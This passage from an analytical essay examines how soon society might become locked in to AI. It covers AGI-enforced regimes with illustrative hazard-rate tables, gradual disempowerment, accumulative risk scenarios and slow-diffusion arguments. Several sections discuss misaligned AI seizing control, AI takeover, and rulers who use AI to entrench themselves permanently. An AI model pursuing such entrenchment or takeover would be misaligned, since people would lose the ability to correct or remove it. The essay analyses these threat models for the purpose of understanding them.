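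MacAskill gets a shorter onset by assuming that AGI is reasonably likely to arrive in our lifetimes and would then drive explosive technological development, which he and Fin Moorhouse also discuss in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Society would race through the relevant technologies in "just years or decades". The onset therefore depends heavily on how much AGI speeds up research. Suppose that the tools for an AGI-enforced constitution would take 100 years of research at today's pace. They would arrive 10 years after AGI if it made research ten times faster, but 50 years after if it only doubled the pace, and physical experiments or negotiations between governments could delay them further.

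MacAskill thinks the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be either very good or very bad, with equal chances as seen from today. A fall of a third could mean a one-in-three chance that this century settles which it will be, with no change in the odds otherwise. It could also mean that this century is certain to shift the odds from 50:50 to about 79:21 in one direction or the other.

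The estimate is his own judgement. It is also less dramatic than it may sound, because two-thirds of the variance would remain in 2100.

### Testing escape velocity

MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to start a process he calls lock-in escape velocity, in which rulers use 10 secure years to secure 20 more, and then another 40. Whether their rule becomes permanent depends on how fast they reduce their hazard rate, the yearly chance of losing power. He gives no hazard rates, so the numbers below are invented for illustration.

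Suppose the hazard is 1% a year during the first 10 years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. The table gives the chance that the regime is still in power.

| Hazard rate | After 10 years | After 70 years | After 310 years | After 10,230 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 90% | 49% | 4% | almost 0 | tends to 0 |
| Halves each period | 90% | 74% | 61% | 37% | tends to 0 |
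| Falls to a quarter each period | 90% | 84% | 82% | 82% | tends to 82% |

If the hazard halves each time the period doubles, every period carries the same risk of about 10%, and the regime will eventually fall. If the hazard instead drops to a quarter each time, each period is about half as risky as the one before, and the regime has about an 82% chance of lasting indefinitely. Rulers must therefore cut the hazard by more than half each time the period doubles to reach escape velocity in the strict sense.

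If rulers miss this target and the hazard only halves, they still have a more than 13% chance of surviving 20 periods, or about 10.5 million years.

If the hazard falls to a quarter of its previous value each period, about half of the total risk to the regime comes in the first 10 years. If the hazard started at 5% instead of 1%, the same rate of decline would give the regime only a 36% chance of lasting indefinitely. Opposition in the early years, while other people still have the means to resist, would therefore do more than the same effort later.

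The result also changes if the rulers cannot remove some small risk, such as a flaw in their AI that adds a constant 0.1% a year to the hazard in the bottom row. This would make almost no difference in the first decade, but it would reduce the chance of lasting 1,000 years to about 30%, and the chance of lasting 10,230 years to almost zero. Escape velocity requires rulers to keep reducing every source of risk, so drift matters a lot for how long a lock-in lasts. It matters less for how soon a lock-in begins, since a regime that eventually fails could still be impossible to remove for centuries.

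The same process could help a society keep its options open. *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, a forum post by MacAskill, suggests that the country leading in AI might pause frontier development for a month and use that time to decide whether to extend the pause. A global convention could adopt a constitution for one year and then renegotiate it. A commenter objected that constitutions with longer and longer terms would themselves be a gradual slide into lock-in. The commenter also noted that the rulers in the original example want power throughout, whereas people who deliberate may change their minds, so it is less clear why each pause should lead to a longer one.

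### Temporary security and permanent control

Rulers may build many of the systems that enable lock-in without planning to entrench themselves. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to speed up the technological and social processes behind wars and shifts of power, so a single year could bring a lot of turmoil. Leaders who wanted only to stay safe and keep their positions for a normal lifetime might then need a much more stable society. MacAskill likewise expects an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid AI-driven progress, to give governments strong reasons to build systems such as widespread surveillance, which could protect both the public from new bioweapons and the people in power.

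A government might, for example, build a network of sensors and AI analysts to detect engineered viruses, and connect it to the triage systems in every hospital. Ten years later, it could use the same equipment to track people who attend protests, just by giving the AI analysts new instructions. Citizens who wanted to dismantle the network would have to accept a higher risk of an undetected epidemic, so they too would find it hard to give up.

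Finnveden and colleagues argue that the first investments in stability could include large fixed costs, such as central enforcement of international agreements or continuous vetting of essential AI systems. Once society has paid these, making the arrangement last a few orders of magnitude longer might be cheap, although they acknowledge that other factors could make each further gain more expensive.

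It also makes the onset easy to miss. In the example, the network became hard to remove when hospitals and police came to rely on it, which could be years before any leader tried to use it for political control. The country might still have courts and elections then that could restrict its use. A future ruler could use this dependence to entrench their power, but would still have to take control of the network.

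### Reliable alignment

The argument assumes that somebody can give AI a fixed goal and rely on it to keep that goal. Yet many people who worry about AI expect alignment to fail. Finnveden replies by distinguishing what is feasible with enough time from what is likely in practice. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, who thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Yudkowsky fears that they will have to succeed at the first critical attempt, without the textbook.

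An established regime would have an easier time aligning its AI. Finnveden and colleagues note that because it could ban competing systems, it could make do with human-level AI that roughly matched its values, and could check that AI using slow and expensive methods. But these advantages come largely from already being dominant. A group still competing for power would have to trust its AI with weapons and policing while rivals rushed to deploy theirs. Finnveden agrees that alignment with limited time still looks hard.

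If alignment fails, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to rule the world rather than ordinary politics to resume. This could also be lock-in under their definition and come just as soon. A later lock-in is more plausible if AI turns out reliable enough for hospitals and offices but not for running an army, and governments recognise the difference.

Another objection on the forum is that a persuasive but mistaken argument might lead an AI away from its original goal, and it is hard to see how anyone could design a filter that reliably blocks such arguments. Finnveden answers that a regime could be "unreasonably conservative". It could give most of its AI systems narrow jobs, let a few work on engineering, and allow none to do anything resembling philosophy. He adds that this seems like a bad idea. It might also be hard to enforce, because engineers often have to decide what counts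 as an acceptable risk.

Institutions that kept thinking might all eventually arrive at similar values. Finnveden and colleagues accept that their claim about stabilising many different value systems would then apply only to institutions that refused to think about some questions.

### A hegemon or a binding treaty

Finnveden agrees that competition between several powers might prevent lock-in, but he sees a non-trivial probability that one institution will become dominant. He also thinks that a world of several powers could stabilise, either because they agree on a compromise or because each secures itself against the others. He holds these views partly because the outcomes sound plausible to him and he has not heard great arguments for any particular alternative. He notes that the paper does not focus on arguing for them.

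MacAskill goes further and expects one country or coalition to become far more powerful than all the others, because he thinks an intelligence explosion would be super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate would keep rising. If two countries both double their capability every year, a one-year lead always means twice the capability, but if the doubling time keeps shrinking, the same lead can grow to ten or a hundred times the capability. The prediction depends on this acceleration and on the follower being unable to copy or steal the leader's advances.

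A treaty could take the place of a hegemon. Two countries often fail to reach an agreement because neither trusts the other to keep it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could design AI systems that represent a compromise between their interests, and give those systems the military power to enforce it. Each side would need to know that the other had not hidden a different goal in its AI. MacAskill thinks future methods for reading neural weights would let them check this, at least in principle. He expects some treaties of this kind to appeal to both sides, though not necessarily for ever.

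Without a hegemon or a treaty, a balance of power could last only if defence stayed easier than attack. MacAskill notes that castles and trench warfare gave defenders an advantage that later weapons overcame. He thinks advanced technology could make such an advantage permanent, particularly between star systems, but the historical record is evidence against this for conflicts on Earth.

### The will to entrench

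People would also have to want lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goal its founders could never change. MacAskill replies by citing a long history of rulers who suppressed opposition, from Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars to the purges of Stalin and Pol Pot. He argues that a ruler who has secured power for a short time has every reason to secure it for a little longer.

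These cases are good evidence that rulers try to keep power and eliminate rival beliefs. They are weaker evidence that rulers would bind themselves to a fixed set of values, since many dictators have preferred to stay free to change course. The distinction may not matter much for MacAskill's argument, because a ruler who never steps down or changes course has the same effect as one who cannot do either.

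People with better motives might also want some permanence, to rule out certain weapons for good or to protect the conditions for open debate. Karnofsky writes on Cold Takes that he finds lock-in scary by default but can imagine good forms of it, such as the permanent protection of human rights. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all changes except those made in ways it endorses, such as voting. AI might enforce election results there for thousands of years, while citizens remained free to vote for manual triage.

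Finally, rulers might decide that permanence isn't worth the resources. In the forum discussion, a commenter asked whether even a single world power might accept some risk of drift in exchange for ten times as much usable storage. Finnveden replied that such a power could reserve the heaviest protection for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers, and would be very rich in any case. He conceded that rulers who care less about the distant future might not think the investment worthwhile. Even they would want to stay in power for as long as they lived, and MacAskill expects technology developed after AGI to let them live indefinitely.

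## The case for years to decades: dependence that accumulates

Society could also become locked in to AI infrastructure without anyone intending it. Hospitals, companies and ministries each adopt AI because it is cheaper or better, and their reliance grows until the people who want to change course no longer have the means. This argument doesn't require a hegemon or an AGI-enforced constitution, but it needs an explanation of why people would not turn back once the arrangement began to hurt them.

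### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. Citizens steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying to, because institutions need human labour and thought to keep running and so have had a reason to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably cooperative. The paper suggests that this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state without it.

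In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. People earn money by doing useful work and spend it on things they want, so the economy largely produces those things. If AI did most of the work, most of the money would by default no longer go to workers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved into more complex jobs, but AI could compete for those jobs too.

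States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wants skilled workers has a reason to fund schools, and police officers can refuse an order. The paper compares a future AI-funded state to rentier states, which live off oil or other outside income. Such governments depend less on their citizens, who pay little tax and take less part in politics. A state that lived off taxes on AI profits might have little reason to listen to its voters.

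Culture has always depended on people to spread it. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed, but AI systems could keep producing and spreading it without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small, early sign of this in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its outbursts, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Chatbots from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was minor, but the personality spread partly because AI systems reproduce it easily.

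Competition pushes institutions to depend on AI. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that does not, and a state may fear falling behind its rivals. People can also stop investing in a skill before AI has replaced it. A student who expects AI to rank patients by 2035 has little reason to study manual triage in 2028, and a nursing school that expects few applicants closes the course. Hospitals then have to use AI because no one is trained to do the work.

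### How one loss leads to another

The state can regulate companies and public opinion can restrain the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these institutions can work against people as easily as for them. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers can likewise pay for lobbying and advertising, and the resulting policies can make it richer.

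Solving the problem in one area may worsen it in another. Suppose a government raises 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would quickly cut off most of that revenue, so the government has to bargain. Thirty years later, AI companies pay 80% of the tax, and the government gives every citizen an income. Citizens may be better off, but a strike now costs the government little, and the government can threaten to withhold their income. Redistribution has solved the economic problem by making people depend on the goodwill of the state. Giving voters more direct power over the state would restore some balance, but it would also give AI-driven culture more influence over the state through the beliefs it had spread among voters.

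People could keep their wealth during this process, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but control a shrinking part of the economy. The paper calls this milder outcome relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

The milder outcome would be hard to notice, since output would rise and services might improve. Wages might rise too, but that would not show that workers' bargaining power was safe. In the paper's simple illustrative model, wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

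### The point of no return

Kulveit and colleagues argue that dependence on AI becomes irreversible when people have become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", long after hospitals or ministries adopt it. They acknowledge that economies and states have done terrible things before, and have changed radically within years. But those institutions relied on people, who kept some influence over them, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An economy and army run by AI could continue without people's support, even if those needs went unmet.

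The argument is therefore partly about who could act. People might see the problem clearly in 2060 and agree on a remedy, yet be unable to impose it through strikes, taxes or military force. The group says the loss would be "effectively irreversible".

The paper gives no date for any of this. It lists the thresholds beyond which human influence is "critically compromised" as a research question, and proposes measuring, among other things, AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. It does quote a forecast by the researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. He puts 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. The paper cites this forecast as related work and does not adopt its dates.

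Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models institutions that keep favouring visible crises over slow, hidden dangers. Each crisis takes money and analysts away from long-term planning. Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive compared with AI, so institutions delegate more to AI, and officials lose the expertise to challenge its recommendations. In the simulation, human capacity falls to an "irreversibility threshold" in 15 to 20 years. The fall takes 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions and serious but unglamorous problems get a guaranteed share of attention.

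These figures assume that AGI already exists, so an estimate of the onset from today would have to add the time until AGI arrives. They also depend on the model's equations and on where the threshold lies. The paper explains the threshold by arguing that rebuilding expertise would compete for funds with crisis response and AI, so rational institutions would not pay for it, but it accepts that an institution could in theory rebuild. The 15 to 20 years therefore measure the time until recovery becomes unattractive under the model's incentives. A shock that changed those incentives, such as a disastrous AI decision, could make recovery attractive again.

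### Quiet irrelevance or sudden collapse

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, also argues that AI could do permanent damage through many small steps. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system suddenly overwhelms humanity, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

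Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, insecure household devices give criminals a way into national networks, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, hospitals and communications fail, and people no longer trust official information enough to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and governments busy with crises at home cannot organise a joint response.

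Kulveit and colleagues cite her paper as related work, but she describes essential systems that stop working, while they describe people losing control of systems that may work better than ever. Her account needs a trigger, so the failure would have a fairly clear date, though the fragility behind it would have taken years to build. The loss of control would have no such date and might happen during a long economic boom. A hospital that kept its manual triage procedure would be much safer in her scenario, because it could still treat patients during a blackout. Keeping the procedure would do little to prevent the loss of control unless hospitals in general still needed enough human staff for the staff to have some bargaining power.

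The two accounts also call for different warning signs. Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies to monitor individual sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks that could spread between banks. Such a network might notice that several power companies relied on the same vulnerable model, but it could easily miss a slow fall in the share of decisions that people make, since no service would be failing.

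The 2040 date in the story is not a forecast. Kasirzadeh says the time axis on her diagram of the two paths is purely illustrative. The diagram also shows partial recoveries, so a society could regain some resilience after an early crisis and still become more fragile overall.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that damage can spread quickly, but much weaker evidence that it would be permanent, because trade and ordinary life resumed. The same connections that spread a failure can also bring in spare parts, engineers and food from places that escaped it.

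### From individual skills to the power grid

Both accounts describe a possible future. In *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim, Lee and colleagues claim that the process has begun. They use "AI lock-in" to mean excessive reliance that makes people lose their skills, leaves them less able to function independently, and makes society vulnerable when AI becomes unavailable or compromised. This is close to functional dependence, since changing suppliers would not bring the skills back.

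They trace the problem at individual, societal and national levels. With AI triage, a nurse might lose confidence in her own judgement. A region might then close its last course in manual triage. During a conflict, a foreign government might order its companies to cut off the service, and every hospital in the country would lose it at once. The individual losses matter more at each level, because a hospital can call in help if one nurse has forgotten the procedure, but not if every nurse in the country has.

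Kim and colleagues use detailed scenarios to show how reliance on AI could escalate from one person losing skills to national infrastructure failing. Scenarios can reveal overlooked weak points, but they cannot show how likely the escalation is or how many years it would take. Researchers can test for individual skill loss directly by measuring people's skills before and after they use AI. Even if some people lose skills, a whole country might not, since employers might pay to keep enough experts. The claim that lock-in is "already emerging" is therefore easier to support for individuals than for nations.

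Critical infrastructure is a harder case, because a failure can affect everyone at once. *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), reports that AI is becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. AI also depends on critical infrastructure, because its data centres need electricity and water and its users reach it through telecommunications.

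This two-way dependence could make recovery much harder than ordinary reliance would. Suppose a grid operator uses a remote AI service to decide which power lines to reconnect after a storm. If the data centre has enough fuel for 48 hours of backup power but repairs take 72, the service will go down before the operator has finished restoring the grid, and it can't come back until the grid does. The operator could still restore the grid if it had engineers who can reconnect the lines by hand, or a smaller model running on its own computers.

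Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace human workers, which would leave fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. They compare this to utilities connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s, and say the utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The consequences of failure vary by sector. A faulty model at a bank might send a customer a needless fraud alert, while one that controls a water utility might cut off the water supply.

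They want governments and companies to act now, before AI's spread through critical infrastructure makes it "both difficult and prohibitively costly to reverse course". They think current investment is large enough to cover the cost of making systems more resilient. A utility that specifies manual controls before it builds a plant pays for some extra equipment and training. If it waits ten years, it may have to shut the plant down to install them and hire manual operators when few are left.

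They describe a window for cheap remedies but do not say how many years it will last. It could close long before reversal becomes impossible. The comparison with the internet fits this reading. Some thirty years after utilities began to connect, their security problems are expensive and persistent, but the utilities can still replace equipment or isolate parts of a network.

### What happened after new GPT versions

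*The Lock-in Hypothesis* reports measurements from actual AI use, but of beliefs rather than infrastructure. Its model of mutual trust describes a loop in which people count the same evidence twice. Suppose nurses suspect that a symptom is harmless, and an AI learns this from their messages. When the AI repeats it, each nurse takes the answer as independent confirmation and grows more confident, and the AI then learns from that confidence. With 100 users and one AI, the loop amplifies itself if each side gives the other's reported beliefs slightly more than a tenth of the weight it gives its own. The researchers note that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so having many users does not guarantee lock-in.

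They tried a version of this with language models in place of people. One hundred simulated users started with opinions taken from Reddit on four disputed questions, such as whether a declining population is good for future generations. In each round, an "authority" read all their opinions and broadcast a summary, and the users revised their views. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on every question. In one case, opinions began in two opposing camps but were tightly clustered near 0.9 after 200 rounds. However, the users were all copies of one small model, instructed to trust the authority to a set degree, and they received no new evidence.

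To study real behaviour, the team used WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and various versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They removed 97,809 of the 837,989 conversations because they looked like automated use. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the rest and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts as leaves and broad themes near the root. Their main tests used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

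To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts at random and found the smallest branch of the tree that contained both. Unrelated concepts meet only near the root, so the branch is large. The score is

D = (log T − log E[T/B]) / log T

where T is the size of the whole tree, B is the size of the shared branch, and E is the average over all pairs. In a tree of a million concepts where every pair shares a branch of 1,000, T/B is also 1,000, so D is (6 − 3)/6 = 0.5. A score of 1 means that the concepts are all unrelated, and 0 means that they are identical.

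Over the year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. Diversity across all concepts fell for both groups. The researchers suggest that people may have found more varied uses for the models, which would raise diversity even if the feedback loop was reducing it.

The team also looked at what happened when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences on users change smoothly, so an abrupt bend in the trend on the day of a switch suggests the new version contributed to it. On the main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches for which there was enough data. The result for GPT-3.5-turbo's second switch was weaker, and one alternative measure moved in the opposite direction. In a separate test on the most active 1% of users, new versions had a negative effect on all six measures,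 but only two of the effects were statistically significant.

The researchers call this early-stage evidence and are not certain why the drops happened. A new version might have attracted people to different tasks, or its answers might have led to narrower follow-up questions. Either could reduce diversity even if the model had learned nothing from earlier users. The team recommends randomised experiments, which companies that run chatbots are best placed to carry out.

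Even a well-established drop in users' range of ideas would not show that the drop is permanent. After one year without a recovery, an observer cannot tell whether the annual hazard rate is 0.1% or 20%. An arrangement with a 20% chance of ending each year survives the first year four times out of five, but lasts about five years on average, compared with about a thousand at 0.1%. Researchers could test permanence better by taking the AI away from some users for several months, or giving them one trained on different data, and seeing whether their range of ideas recovered.

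The model's equations also allow for recovery, because a false belief becomes permanent only if trust stays above the threshold. If the product of trust and group size stays at 1.1 for 100 rounds, an early error grows to about 117 times its original size. If the product then falls to 0.9, the error shrinks back to its original size in about 90 more rounds, while users keep gathering evidence of their own. A scandal that made people doubt the AI could thus reverse the process, provided they still had some independent way to check its answers.

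### From costly to impossible

The argument from accumulation is most convincing when it claims that reversal gets harder each year, as skills disappear and institutions adapt to AI. Its weakest step is the inference that reversal will eventually become impossible in practice. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. People may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Someone who predicts permanence has to explain how each of these would stop working.

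Dependence on AI can be very expensive to end without being "practically irreversible" in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense. Suppose a country would have to spend 2% of GDP a year for 15 years to train staff and rebuild manual systems in its hospitals, banks and utilities. Voters might refuse in a normal year and accept after a month-long outage, but the country could pay in either case.

Competition makes the step more plausible. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. If two economies start out equal, and one limits AI and grows at 3% a year while the other grows at 8%, the second will be about 2.6 times as large as the first after 20 years. The first may then fear for its security. It could not safely limit AI alone, but the two could do so together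 if each could check that the other was keeping its promise.

Agreement becomes impossible only if the people who want it can no longer influence their own governments. That loss of influence gives Kulveit and colleagues their best answer to the objection about cost, because a population without economic or political power could not end its dependence on AI, however much it was willing to spend. But AI would have to replace people across most of the economy, the civil service and the armed forces before they lost that power. A country could depend on AI triage, AI-managed power and AI-written software for decades before that happened, and its government would still need human taxpayers and soldiers.

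## The case for centuries, or for no lock-in

Few writers forecast outright that AI infrastructure will take centuries to become irreversible, so the case for that view rests mostly on arguments people made for other purposes. Some writers hold that human affairs never stop changing, which would mean that no arrangement built around AI could last. Others expect AI to spread slowly or people to resist it. Either would delay lock-in, though not necessarily by centuries.

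Anyone who expects lock-in to be centuries away has to believe that the yearly chance of it is very low. If that chance is constant, and lock-in is as likely to begin in the next 300 years as after them, the chance is about 0.23% a year. That still leaves a 21% probability that lock-in begins within the first hundred years, so even someone whose best guess is three centuries would have a reason to keep courses in manual triage open now.

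### Ord's "small number of centuries"

A well-known passage in *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) could be read as such a forecast. It argues that the present period of high risk is "unlikely to last more than a small number of centuries". The period began with the first atomic bomb, when humanity gained the power to destroy itself. Ord's best guess for the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse in the twentieth century is about 1 in 100. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe in this century at about 1 in 6. An existential catastrophe is anything that permanently destroys humanity's potential, including a totalitarian regime that rules everyone and keeps itself in power indefinitely, which Ord called "a world in chains" in a 2019 talk.

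Humanity could not sustain such a risk for long. At a constant 1 in 6 per century, it would have a 58% chance of avoiding catastrophe for three centuries and a 16% chance of avoiding it for ten. Ord expects the risk to rise further if people's power keeps growing faster than their wisdom. So the period must end, either because people reduce the risk or because the catastrophe happens.

Ord's sentence gives centuries as a limit on how long the danger can last, not as an estimate of when society will become unable to give up AI. His argument would fit a permanent AI-run dictatorship that began in 2060 as well as one that began in 2260.

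Ord hopes that something closer to a slow onset will follow. He thinks humanity will probably survive the period and could then reach "existential security", where the risk is low and stays low. If the risk were one in a million per century, a catastrophe would take about a million centuries on average. People could use that time for a "long reflection" on which future is best before committing to one. The choice of values would stay open for a very long time, but Ord also wants norms and institutions that keep the risk low for ever, and these would have to be very hard to reverse. For example, if inspectors relied on AI to detect engineered viruses, dependence on AI could lock in early to keep other choices open.

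### Would present choices wash out?

The historical argument is broader, because it casts doubt on lasting influence of any kind. Regimes have fallen, creeds have split or died out, and engineers have replaced one dominant technology after another. Many founders and rulers used armies, schools and priesthoods to try to make their influence permanent. If their efforts faded, today's decisions about chips and software should also lose their influence over time.

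History can supply a rough probability of lock-in. Written records go back about 5,000 years, and the whole world did not lock in during any of those 50 centuries. If we know only that something has not happened in the previous *n* periods, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it happens in the next period at 1/(*n* + 2). With *n* = 50, the chance of lock-in during the next century is 1/52, or just under 2%, and the cumulative chance does not reach one half until 51 centuries have passed.

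This result depends heavily on which periods count. A world government became feasible only recently, and counting only the eight decades since 1945 gives a 10% chance of lock-in in the next decade and an even chance within nine decades. The long record is good evidence that writing, armies and priesthoods could not make an arrangement permanent, but much weaker evidence about tools that did not yet exist.

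A simple model shows how the effects of a choice could fade. Suppose a society runs its hospitals either with or without AI triage, and each century has a 20% chance of switching. A society that starts with AI triage has an 80% chance of using it after one century, 54% after five and 50.3% after ten. A society that starts without it has a 49.7% chance of using it after ten centuries, so by then the original choice makes almost no difference.

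People who raise this objection often make an exception for human extinction, which looks permanent. MacAskill argues that this exception is weaker than it appears. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. If both chances were 50%, the region would have a 25% chance of staying empty.

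On these figures, preventing extinction would mostly affect which civilisation occupies the region. That matters only if one civilisation would be better than another. MacAskill makes a similar point about AI takeover, after which the AI would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who thinks this would make the distant future worse already accepts that an event this century can predictably affect how good civilisation is, not just whether one exists.

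### The roulette ball

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill also answers the historical argument. He argues that past upheaval does not show that upheaval will continue, and compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles into a slot. He gives reasons to expect some causes of upheaval to weaken. Besides ending ageing and suppressing revolts, technology could help rulers forecast the results of their decisions and avoid mistakes that would remove them from power. It could also protect them from floods, droughts and disease.

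To include this settling in the triage model, suppose the chance of switching is 20% in the first century, as before, but halves every century after that. A society that starts with AI then has about a 70% chance of using it in the very long run, compared with about 30% for one that starts without it. The first choice still matters after a million years because switching becomes rare before it can erase the difference.

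The long-run figures depend heavily on when the settling begins. If the chance of switching stays at 20% for five centuries and only then starts to halve, they are 53% and 47%. Someone could therefore accept MacAskill's analogy and still think that most present choices will have little lasting effect.

The roulette analogy shows that constant change need not continue for ever, but not that it will end soon. A roulette ball slows down because friction takes away its energy and nobody pushes it again, whereas inventions and conflicts keep giving society new pushes. MacAskill expects enormous change during an intelligence explosion. His short timeline for lock-in comes from a separate assumption that AGI will greatly speed up research. If AI sped up research only slightly, new inventions could keep upsetting the established order for centuries.

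### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will transform society so quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they liken AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider transformative but normal.

They distinguish several processes that run at different speeds. Invention creates new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use increases. A laboratory might improve its methods within months, while hospitals need many years to reorganise around the result.

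Safety concerns slow the last step most where mistakes can do serious harm. In an earlier paper, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 ways organisations use predictions about people to make decisions about them, such as setting insurance premiums or judging criminal risk. Most used statistical techniques that were already decades old. More complex models are harder to test before use. A sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly depended on doctors having already recognised the condition.

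The law often requires this caution. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the American regulator of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act, and they expect diffusion to stay slow wherever the consequences are serious.

Organisations also need time to change how they work. Factory owners took decades to do so after electricity became available. Much of what hospital staff know is not written down, and privacy rules may stop a hospital from sharing patient data with an AI company. Each hospital may therefore have to learn separately how to use AI well. Some products also need years of real-world practice. AlphaZero learned to play games such as chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of work because developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed.

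Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's main economic and social effects will take decades. They call this their median outcome but give no probabilities. They do not claim that progress will stop there, and say they do not know what would come next.

Society could come to depend on AI even if it takes decades to spread. "AI as Normal Technology" gives electricity as an example of a normal technology, and no hospital could now give up electricity. Suppose a country's hospitals adopt AI triage at a steady rate over 40 years, starting in 2026. By 2046 half of them use it, and nursing schools stop teaching manual triage. If the nurses who know manual triage are evenly distributed across a 40-year career, half of them will have retired by 2066. It would then be very hard to go back, even though adoption had been slow.

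Slow adoption would, however, give people time to build in ways to reverse it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They favour audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and designs that let people undo an AI system's actions. They do not want a person to approve every decision, because that person tends to start approving decisions without checking them, or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They acknowledge that companies will always be tempted to let AI handle larger tasks without supervision, but expect this to be limited because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using.

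That check works best against unreliable AI. A hospital has good reason to keep its nurses in practice if its triage service makes a serious mistake every week. But if serious mistakes come ten years apart, managers have little reason to pay for the practice, and nurses could lose the skill long before the next failure.

### Later revisions

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that AI may transform society on the scale of electricity or the industrial revolutions. He still expects this to take decades because many bottlenecks lie between a more capable model and its effects on the economy. The interviewer, Yascha Mounk, replied that a change on the scale of electricity seems fairly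 abnormal, however long it takes.

In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves better at AI research. This leaves more room for a sudden break than the 2025 essay, which presented its case for slow effects as valid even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Narayanan still denies that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

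*AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, since a slow start can precede an abrupt change, but anyone who expects an abrupt change still has to give independent reasons for it.

Slow diffusion is also compatible with early supplier lock-in. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their most important essays, includes a July 2026 essay by Narayanan and Akash Kapur with "Enterprise Lock-in" in its title. A company could become tied to one AI provider in a few years while most of the economy had barely begun to reorganise.

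### Resistance as a brake

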